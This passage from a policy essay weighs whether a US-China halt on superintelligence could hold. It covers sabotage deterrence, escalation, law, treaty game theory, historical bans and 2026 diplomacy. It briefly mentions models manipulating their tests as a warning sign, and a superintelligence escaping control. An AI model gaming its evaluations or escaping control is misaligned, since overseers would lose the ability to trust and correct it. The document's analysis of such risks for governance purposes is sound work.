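China might not feel so threatened in the first place. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that China could probably steal the American model, or protect its nuclear weapons well enough to deter the United States. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, none giving one country total control. If he is right, a country would gain less by breaking the halt, which makes the halt easier to enforce but also gives rivals less reason to enforce it.

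### Escalation between nuclear powers

Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other states bombed them. The United States and China both do, so a strike by either on the other's data centres could start a nuclear war. Suppose a rival's project has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a strike has a 50% chance of preventing it. The strike removes 10 percentage points of risk, so it does more harm than good if it has more than a 10% chance of starting an equally terrible war. If the war would be half as bad, the limit is 20%. If the strike only delays the project and nobody uses the delay to make it safer, even a small risk of war is too much.

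Mazarr and two RAND colleagues feared that MAIM would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race causes this danger, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. They are right that the temptation to attack exists with or without their plan. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also warns that fear of an American lead may tempt other countries into preventive conflict. Whether announcing the steps in advance makes war less likely depends on how well each side can judge the other's progress through spies.

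*Against racing to AGI* points out that if developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other gentler forms of sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want the strongest possible security.

Mazarr proposes almost the reverse. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would disperse and harden their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, and say their strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of AI. Both plans could lower the risk of war. But a country with dispersed, hardened data centres would be much harder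 to stop if it broke a halt, so governments that pursue this kind of safety give up some of their power to enforce a halt.

### Whether force would be legal

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another unless the target state consents, the Security Council authorises it, or the attacker is defending itself against an actual or imminent armed attack. Two law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, conclude in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack. They were writing about ordinary competition in AI. A government with strong evidence that a project was about to produce an uncontrollable superintelligence would have a better claim to self-defence, but no court has ruled on such a claim.

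The MIRI draft relies on self-defence and stretches it to cover pre-emptive action. Members that sign Article XII have perhaps consented to such action in advance, but a state that stays out has not, and it is the state the coalition would be most likely to attack.

Covert sabotage is easier to justify. Corn and Jensen think that most cyber operations, including corrupting a rival's training data, would not count as "force". Such operations could still be illegal if they coerced a state over matters it is entitled to decide for itself, and trying to make a state abandon an AI project might well do that.

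A state with a lawful reason to use force must also fight lawfully. Just Security's legal analysis of the Iranian attacks on Amazon treats these as separate requirements, so a lawful reason for going to war does not excuse an unlawful attack on a data centre that serves hospitals and banks.

### Treaties that members keep out of self-interest

The alternative to these threats is an agreement that no country wants to leave. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) examines what countries can achieve through environmental treaties that no third party can enforce. He finds that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the problem.

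An invented example shows why. Ten countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 10, and each cut is worth 3 to every country. If all ten cut, each gains 30 − 10, or 20. But a country that leaves still gets 27 from the other nine's cuts and pays nothing, so countries keep leaving until four remain. Those four gain 12 − 10, or 2 each. If one more left, the other three would each pay 10 for a benefit of 9 and would give up, so all four stay. If each cut were worth only 1.1 to every country, cooperation would be worthwhile only with all ten, so all ten would stay, but each would gain just 1. In this example, many countries can sustain full cooperation only when they gain little from it. FAO's *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a study for the United Nations food agency, reaches the same conclusion. It finds better prospects for small groups and cites the four-country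 treaty on North Pacific fur seals as a success.

Unlike a country that leaves a pollution treaty and still enjoys the cleaner air, a country that leaves a halt on superintelligence to build it destroys the safety that the halt provided. A country that fears the technology enough to be in a stag hunt does not want to build it while the others hold back. For such countries the treaty is close to self-enforcing, and inspections matter more than penalties.

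Punishing a violator raises the same free-rider problem as cutting pollution. Sanctions cost money and military strikes risk war, but every member benefits if they work, so each would prefer that another member impose the penalty. Threatened penalties are more believable when imposing them involves little expense or risk. Members could agree to sell advanced chips only to one another, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside it. Scher and colleagues also suggest rewarding members with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

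Rewards are better at getting a reluctant state to join than at keeping it from cheating. In an earlier example, a state that saw no danger in superintelligence valued a race at 2, a halt at 0 and building alone at 10. Benefits worth 3 would persuade it to sign. But if losing those benefits were its only punishment for cheating, other members would need a 77% chance of catching it to deter it.

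## What earlier bans and moratoria show

Governments and scientists have used most of these tools before, from trade bans to air strikes, to restrict other dangerous technologies. Some of the restrictions have lasted for decades, and one failed before it took effect.

### The plan to abolish the atomic bomb

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up on certain conditions. The offer began as a report by a committee under two officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main author. The committee thought inspections alone could not control atomic energy, so it wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would gain a great advantage if the system broke down.

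Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan in June 1946, made it much tougher. Violators would have faced "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no state could veto (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The Soviet Union would have had to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until late in the process. The Soviet counter-offer reversed the order. The United States would destroy its bombs within three months, each state would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain.

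The Soviet Union had an obvious reason to cheat, and it was already building a bomb with the help of secrets stolen from the American laboratory at Los Alamos. In December 1946 ten members of the United Nations commission voted for Baruch's plan and none voted against, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

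Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. An AI halt could run into the same dispute about who goes first, if each government wants to inspect the other's data centres before it gives anything up. MIRI's proposed staged start, in which both sides take small steps together, is partly an answer to this.

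The plan also relied on technical beliefs that were wrong. Its designers thought they could treat uranium so that it could fuel power plants but not bombs, which is impossible. They also thought uranium was rare. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, notes that by the 1950s it had proved too common for anyone to control the mines. A halt that depends on counting chips relies on a similar assumption, that advanced AI will keep needing large numbers of them.

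### Stopping the bomb from spreading

Later efforts were less ambitious. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites but does not own them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon by 1967 keep their weapons for the time being, in return for a promise to pursue disarmament. It forbids all other members from acquiring them. The treaty now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

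Bleek counts 31 countries in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen of them launched a programme, and ten acquired weapons. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, which leaves nine nuclear-armed states. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that these nine had a total of 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

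Six of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons had them before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, if we count Israel, which has never confirmed that it has any. That is about one new nuclear state every four years from 1945 to 1970, compared with one every 14 years since. The treaty may not be the only reason for the slowdown. The countries that most wanted the bomb built it first, and some of the others could rely on American protection. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that statistical studies have reached conflicting results. Another CSIS article, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and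 North Korea left before its first test.

Iran shows how inspections can fail. An Iranian opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the United States left the 2015 agreement on Iran's programme in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Iran then began to break the agreement's limits.

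The air strikes of June 2025 heavily damaged Iran's nuclear programme but also left UN inspectors with much less information. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that they have not visited the bombed sites since and cannot verify what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which is close to weapons grade and potentially enough for ten bombs. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month. Iran says it will not discuss inspections while the United States threatens to attack again, and in November 2026 its parliament was debating whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). A coalition that bombed a suspected AI project might likewise know less afterwards about what remained.

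Inspections can also end because of a dispute over something else. Russia stopped American inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, in August 2022. Six months later it suspended its participation in the treaty, and President Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason.

### Biological weapons and a secret Soviet programme

The United States gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, then banned their development, production and possession, and almost 190 states have joined. It has no inspectors, and members are supposed to share information and consult one another about suspected violations.

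The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the convention and broke it from the start. Its secret programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at ostensibly civilian institutes. Soviet officials who doubted that the Americans had stopped could tell themselves that they were only keeping up. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when senior scientists defected, beginning in 1989. The Soviet Union never faced a serious penalty for the programme, which President Yeltsin admitted to in 1992.

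The convention has still helped to make these weapons disreputable, and no state openly claims a right to them. But states found them fairly easy to give up, because germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield and the great powers had nuclear weapons anyway. When negotiators later proposed a system of verification, the United States rejected it, partly to protect companies' secrets, and AI companies would have much more to protect.

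### Two limits that scientists set for themselves

In July 1974, a group of prominent biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. The group worried that the experiments could give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or spread genes from viruses that cause cancer. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them later as the fears faded.

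Any laboratory that ignored the moratorium could have beaten its rivals to a discovery, but to get the credit it would have had to publish the work and so reveal the breach. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium in the seven months it lasted. The guidelines, however, were broken in 1977, when a team in San Francisco racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a piece of DNA that the authorities had not yet approved. By then there was money in the field, as Genentech, the first company to commercialise the technique, had opened in 1976.

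In 2023 the Future of Life Institute requested a pause about as long as Berg's, but from companies that were already competing for customers. Berg's group had addressed a small circle of academics who had nothing to sell yet.

Scientists have had more trouble with heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to start a pregnancy until it was safe and had broad public support. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a third child was born later. By 2020 about 75 countries prohibited the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, some with exceptions.

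A journalist found records of He Jiankui's clinical trial just before He announced the birth of gene-edited babies. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, but none had raised a public alarm. He seems to have expected fame, but scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China then wrote a specific ban into its criminal law. No other births of gene-edited babies came to light in the next few years. The punishment probably helped deter others, but there was also little to gain, since parents who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead.

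### The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of these agreements. Governments signed it in 1987 to cut the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. They soon turned the cuts into a phase-out, which rich countries had to finish by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Its 198 parties have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals it covers.

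CFCs were cheap and useful, so producers had reason to cheat, and smuggling them was profitable in the 1990s. But the Montreal Protocol gave governments strong reasons to take part. Members could not import CFCs from non-members from 1990, or export CFCs to them from 1993. A fund has since paid developing countries more than $4 billion to help them switch to substitutes. Companies such as DuPont could profit from selling these substitutes, which also helped.

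Atmospheric measurements eventually reveal cheating on the ban on ozone-depleting gases. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell sharply. The cheating had gone on for years but did limited damage, because damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of gas, and one group of factories adds only a little.

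### How long until somebody succeeds

A halt on superintelligence could not survive that kind of cheating, because one success might be enough for a catastrophe. For AI, the most useful measure of these limits is therefore how long they held before anybody obtained what they forbade:

| Limit | Start | First known success in breaking it | Time it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | North Korea, a former member, tests a bomb in 2006 | 36 years |
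| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | Soviet programme already running | None |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | July 1974 | None known | 7 months, its full length |
| Norm against heritable gene editing | December 2015 | Birth of the twins in 2018 | About 3 years |
| Worldwide CFC phase-out | 2010 | Emissions of CFC-11 rise after 2012 | About 2 to 3 years |

The nuclear figure makes the treaty look more effective than it was, because it leaves out states that never joined, such as India, which tested a nuclear device in 1974. By Bleek's count, 21 of the 31 countries that considered acquiring nuclear weapons (68%) never did, which is a good record for a treaty meant to limit the number of nuclear states. But if five AI developers each had the same 68% chance of refraining, and decided independently, the chance that all five would refrain would be only 14%.

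By this measure, a halt of a few years looks more realistic than one of several decades. The record of countries that considered building a nuclear bomb is also a reason to act early. Of the 31 that considered it, 14 never launched a programme, but more than half of the other 17 succeeded. The more determined countries were no doubt more likely to start, but a programme also acquires a budget and staff who want it to continue.

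### How AI compares

| Technology | Commercial value when the limits began | Visibility of cheating | Who could do it | Military worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Small, though many hoped for cheap power | Good for tests and large plants | One state in 1946, dozens later | Very high |
| Biological weapons | None, but drug makers use similar equipment | Poor | Many states | Doubtful |
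| Recombinant DNA | Little yet | Fair, because scientists publish | A small circle of laboratories | Uncertain |
| Heritable gene editing | Small | Fair, once a child is born | Many laboratories and clinics | None |
| CFCs | Large, but substitutes were coming | Good, with some delay | A limited number of producers | None |
| Advanced AI | Very large | Good for big data centres, poor for small ones | A few developers, more as methods improve | Possibly decisive |

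AI is the only one of these technologies with both great commercial and great military value. CFCs were the most profitable of the others, but their makers could sell substitutes, while AI companies have no full substitute for superintelligence. Private companies also lead AI development, whereas states controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its early decades. Carlsmith expects that an international system would have to be more intrusive than existing arms control to overcome these incentives.

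AI development is harder to detect than nuclear weapons work but easier to detect than biological weapons work. A large data centre is about as conspicuous as a uranium plant, but a forbidden training run uses the same chips as a permitted one, just as a germ-warfare laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements that required verification, but only two other major arms agreements since the Second World War that did. Verifying an AI agreement would therefore require governments to do something they have rarely managed outside the nuclear field. Dissidents, defectors and a journalist exposed the cheating in Iran, the Soviet Union and China, which supports the case for protecting whistleblowers.

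The danger from AI is also harder to see. When Baruch made his offer, people knew what had happened to Hiroshima, while the worst risks of AI are still predictions. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a crisis can make extreme proposals politically possible, but waiting for an AI disaster on that scale would mean suffering the kind of harm a treaty is meant to prevent.

The small number of frontier developers is an advantage that may not last. In September 1944 two American science officials advised that other countries could catch up on the atomic bomb within four years. The Soviet Union tested its own 49 months after the first American test, despite intense secrecy. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that although most AI chips are in American data centres, their number in smaller countries is growing fast. It adds that once a dangerous model existed, nobody could verify its deletion. The owner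 can always keep a copy, whereas inspectors could check South Africa's nuclear material after it dismantled its bombs.

The comparison is most discouraging on military value, because no great power in these cases gave up a weapon that it thought would decide its future. The United States gave up biological weapons while it had nuclear weapons in reserve, and the five recognised nuclear powers have kept their arsenals. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a state with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back gains little from more, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful. This makes a halt harder, at least for governments that expect to control superintelligence.

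### Examples picked after the fact

We cannot estimate how often restraint works from five cases chosen because they are well known. Advocates of a halt tend to cite Asilomar and Montreal, while opponents prefer the Baruch Plan, and anyone can support either view by choosing the right cases. Successful bans may also be famous partly because they were easy, since states readily give up things they do not much want.

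Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that people are too pessimistic about restraint because they remember the weapons that states built better than the ones they decided against. Edward Teller, who helped to invent the hydrogen bomb, wanted one with a yield of 10 gigatons, roughly 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on weapons that would scatter radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed.

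Restraint could look rarer than it was if historians know less about the technologies that states gave up. Suppose states considered 100 dangerous technologies, built 70 and gave up 30. If historians know about 60 of those built but only 10 of those given up, restraint will seem to have happened in 14% of cases instead of 30%.

But an unbuilt weapon is evidence of restraint only if somebody could have built it and had a good reason to want it. A 10-gigaton bomb would have been of little use to an air force that could already destroy any city. Other abandoned projects were too expensive or did not work. Bleek's count is better evidence because it includes the countries that gave up as well as those that succeeded, though it too misses any programmes that stayed secret.

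*Paths Untaken* is cautious about applying its findings to AI. States and companies have found it easier to abandon technologies that took a long time to build, earned nothing during development and belonged to a single institution. AI, by contrast, has several competing developers who earn money from each new model. The overlooked cases show that people don't always build whatever they can, but few of them resemble a technology that pays for its own development.

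## Whether the United States and China would take part

The United States and China have the most advanced AI industries, so a halt could not work without both of them. By early December 2026 neither government had offered to slow down, even on condition that the other did. They had agreed to talk and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to limit what their companies could build.

### What American officials say

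President Trump usually talks about AI as a contest. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). Before he met President Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026).

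Trump had softened a little by 19 November, when the two leaders met in Shenzhen. He told NBC it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but also said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

*MAD problem* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled much of the AI diplomacy with China, as telling the Wall Street Journal in April, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over."

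Trump's views on guardrails have shifted within weeks, so they are weak evidence about what he might sign in a year. His administration's dislike of international bodies may be a more lasting obstacle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The MIRI draft relies on an international technical body, which Kratsios would presumably reject. A two-country deal in which the United States and China inspected each other's companies would avoid this objection, but not Trump's.

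### What Chinese officials say

Chinese officials talk much more about keeping AI under control, but they have not agreed to slow down either. When a reporter asked about Amodei's September essay, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The essay had called both for a slowdown and for the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and chip-making equipment, so it is hard to tell which proposal Guo was rejecting. Anton Leicht and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, believe the reply owed more to geopolitics than to a settled position. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), they suggest that China may change its mind if its own companies' models begin to show signs of catastrophic risk.

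On 8 December, after Amodei's conditional offer to back a global pause, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China would agree to slow AI development in this way. According to Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, the spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that the ministry had noted the remarks, but did not say whether China would agree. She said that governments should find the right degree of regulation and promptly improve their safeguards against losing control, and that China supported talks at the United Nations and similar bodies on a global framework with broad consensus.

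Mao neither accepted nor refused the idea. A diplomat has little reason to commit her government in reply to a company's chief executive, so her answer reveals little about how China would respond to a formal American offer. It does show that the two governments disagree about where to negotiate, since China prefers the United Nations and the Trump administration rejects global governance.

Xi called in Washington for AI to be "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), and he repeated the point in Shenzhen. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. A Guardian headline, which Leicht and Singer link to, reports that China's spy chief warned of a threat to Communist Party rule.

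A government can fear that nobody will control AI, or that AI will weaken the government's control over its citizens. Only the first fear would give China a reason to want both countries to stop. In the earlier example, a state with a 60% chance of winning the race preferred a binding halt once it put the risk of doom at a little over 2%. It is unclear from Xi's public remarks whether he puts the risk that high.

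If China did want a halt, it would have some practice in controlling its developers. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese AI regulations, which include mandatory registration and testing of models, as the most extensive and detailed in the world, and judges that they have not dramatically slowed innovation.

### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time:

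| Meeting | What officials said the two sides had agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To hold talks between the governments on AI | What the talks would cover |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | What counts as an incident, who runs the channel and what follows an alert |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails" | What "minimum" means |
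| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in major military decisions | How either side would check |

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the May agreement. In September the two sides also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, so the new dialogue covers AI in general, not only systems that far exceed the best human experts. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) point out gaps in the plan for the incident channel.

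Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that their dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

American officials' account of the Shenzhen meeting goes further than China's. Bessent named the agreement on military decisions as one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), includes Xi's call for human control but not the military agreement or minimum guardrails. China may well accept both, but a government can more easily back out of a promise that only the other side has announced.

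Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Why the leader and the follower both hesitate

The United States has far more computing power than China, so by agreeing to a halt it would give up a race it expects to win. A halt would spare China a race it expects to lose, but China might be agreeing to stay behind, or the United States might cheat.

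The earlier model can put numbers on this. Let winning again be worth 10, losing −10 and doom −90, with a 5% risk of doom. If a state has a probability *q* of winning, a race is worth 0.95 × (20*q* − 10) − 4.5 to it. A halt that both sides keep is worth 0, and keeping a halt while the rival secretly builds is worth −14. The last column below shows how likely cheating by the rival would have to be before the state preferred a race to a halt:

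| State's chance of winning a race | Value of a race to it | Chance of cheating it would tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 | None; it prefers to race |
| 60% | −2.6 | 19% |
| 50% | −4.5 | 32% |
| 40% | −6.4 | 46% |
| 20% | −10.2 | 73% |

On these numbers, a leader confident of winning would refuse a halt even if everyone else would comply with it. A follower with little hope of winning would join even if it strongly doubted that others would comply. The United States should therefore be harder to persuade than China.

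China may be less willing to take part than this suggests, because it may not think it is losing the AI race. Castillo and Chan report that Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators claimed that Trump wanted the September talks because he feared China was gaining the upper hand.

China may also dislike the terms. Tong Zhao, a Carnegie expert on nuclear arms control, says in *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century have left officials wary of being locked into second place. If a state has a 40% chance of winning a race and values permanent second place at −5 instead of 0, the highest chance of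 the other side cheating that it would tolerate falls from 46% to 16%. If that state had a 50% chance of winning, it would refuse a halt even if it knew the other side would comply.

New chip controls just before a summit make this suspicion worse. The United States could reduce it by offering China monitored access to chips during a halt, but China could use those chips to race if the halt collapsed.

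American officials also have to judge how large their lead is. Bessent says that China's own chips are "probably many years behind", but also that American companies must keep their lead. The estimates given earlier put China's models between two and twelve months behind. *America First* raises the possibility that the United States could slow down for a while without China's agreement if its lead in AI were long enough, but a lead of years in chips does not mean that it could slow down for years.

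AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that the United States cannot rely on its advantage in computing power forever, because ten times as much computing power gives much less than ten times the performance. This is a reason to negotiate while China still has something to gain from a deal.

In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects the premise that China would keep going if the United States slowed down, calling it one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries. If Graylin is right, the main American argument against a halt fails. The United States could find out without giving up much by making China a specific offer, which would test Chinese intentions better than asking again at a press conference.

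### Whether a pact needs trust

Most analysts expected little from the September meeting. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues forecast little agreement in *AI Safety* (2026). In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026), Campbell thought a sweeping deal to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for agreement on the most dangerous risks. The Atlantic Council was similarly cautious in *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), though the full headline adds "Don't count them out either."

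Leicht and Singer describe several obstacles within the United States. The companies would have to agree on what a slower pace means and how to check it. The government would then have to let them coordinate, write the rules into law so that nobody could defect, and extend the approach to other countries. Leicht thinks Trump is not interested and Congress is unlikely to act in time. Singer adds that the science of verification is still at an early stage.

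Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, is more hopeful. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree only on what counts as a catastrophe, which warning signs come before it, and which development work must slow or stop when those signs appear. They would stop trying to agree on values or on a speed limit for AI. The signs could include AI doing much more AI research by itself, models getting better at manipulating their tests, and unusual jumps in compute use. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but she thinks it is enough to make cheating so easy to detect, and its consequences so severe, that both sides do better by complying.

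Whether this is achievable depends on how much each side thinks it could win, since a bigger prize requires a higher chance of detection to deter cheating. A president who believes that whoever wins AI wins everything would be very hard to deter. Governments that see the prize as limited or the danger as large could make Wagman's pact work without trusting each other, but they would also find an ordinary halt easier to accept.

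The leader would also usually reach a warning sign before the follower. If the pact used the AI-research threshold that Anthropic has already met, and stopped only the company that crossed it, American companies would have to stop while Chinese ones caught up. If it stopped everyone, China would have to halt work because of something it could not see inside an American laboratory. It would be fairer to start with jumps in compute, because each side can partly observe them from outside.

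### Steps towards a halt, and steps instead of one

A smaller agreement is most likely to lead to a halt if it produces something a halt would need, as joint tests of verification would. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which helped later arms control. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. An AI equivalent might be to install power sensors in one data centre in each country and check whether the sensors detect a training run that both sides arranged in advance. Neither government would have to accept a limit or reveal its best methods.

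Starting work on verification before deciding on a halt would save time. Harack and colleagues thought verification needed five years of work. If the two governments began now and decided in three years that they wanted a halt, they would have two years left to wait instead of five.

Shared warning signs could lead to a halt if the United States and China also agreed what they would do when one appeared, because a list of signs alone would not oblige either country to act.

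The incident channel could help by giving each government evidence from the other's laboratories, which may be needed to change minds in Beijing. But some people in China suspect that Americans use safety concerns to control the technology, so they might dismiss an American warning. The channel might also exclude cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which did minimal damage, because the United States proposed it for incidents that threaten national security. Neither side can assume that the channel would survive a quarrel. China ended climate talks with the United States in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

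Models in both countries could become safer if the United States and China exchanged testing methods. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that the two sides could discuss broader approaches to testing if technical details proved too sensitive. Better tests would help inspectors during a future halt, but they would also give companies more confidence to release the next model, so the exchange could make a race safer without making a halt more likely.

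The rule on military decisions is the most likely substitute for a halt. It builds on a 2024 agreement about AI in nuclear command, could prevent an accidental war, and lets both leaders show that they are keeping AI under human control. But it restricts only how armies use AI, not how capable developers make it, and it would not constrain a superintelligence that had escaped control.
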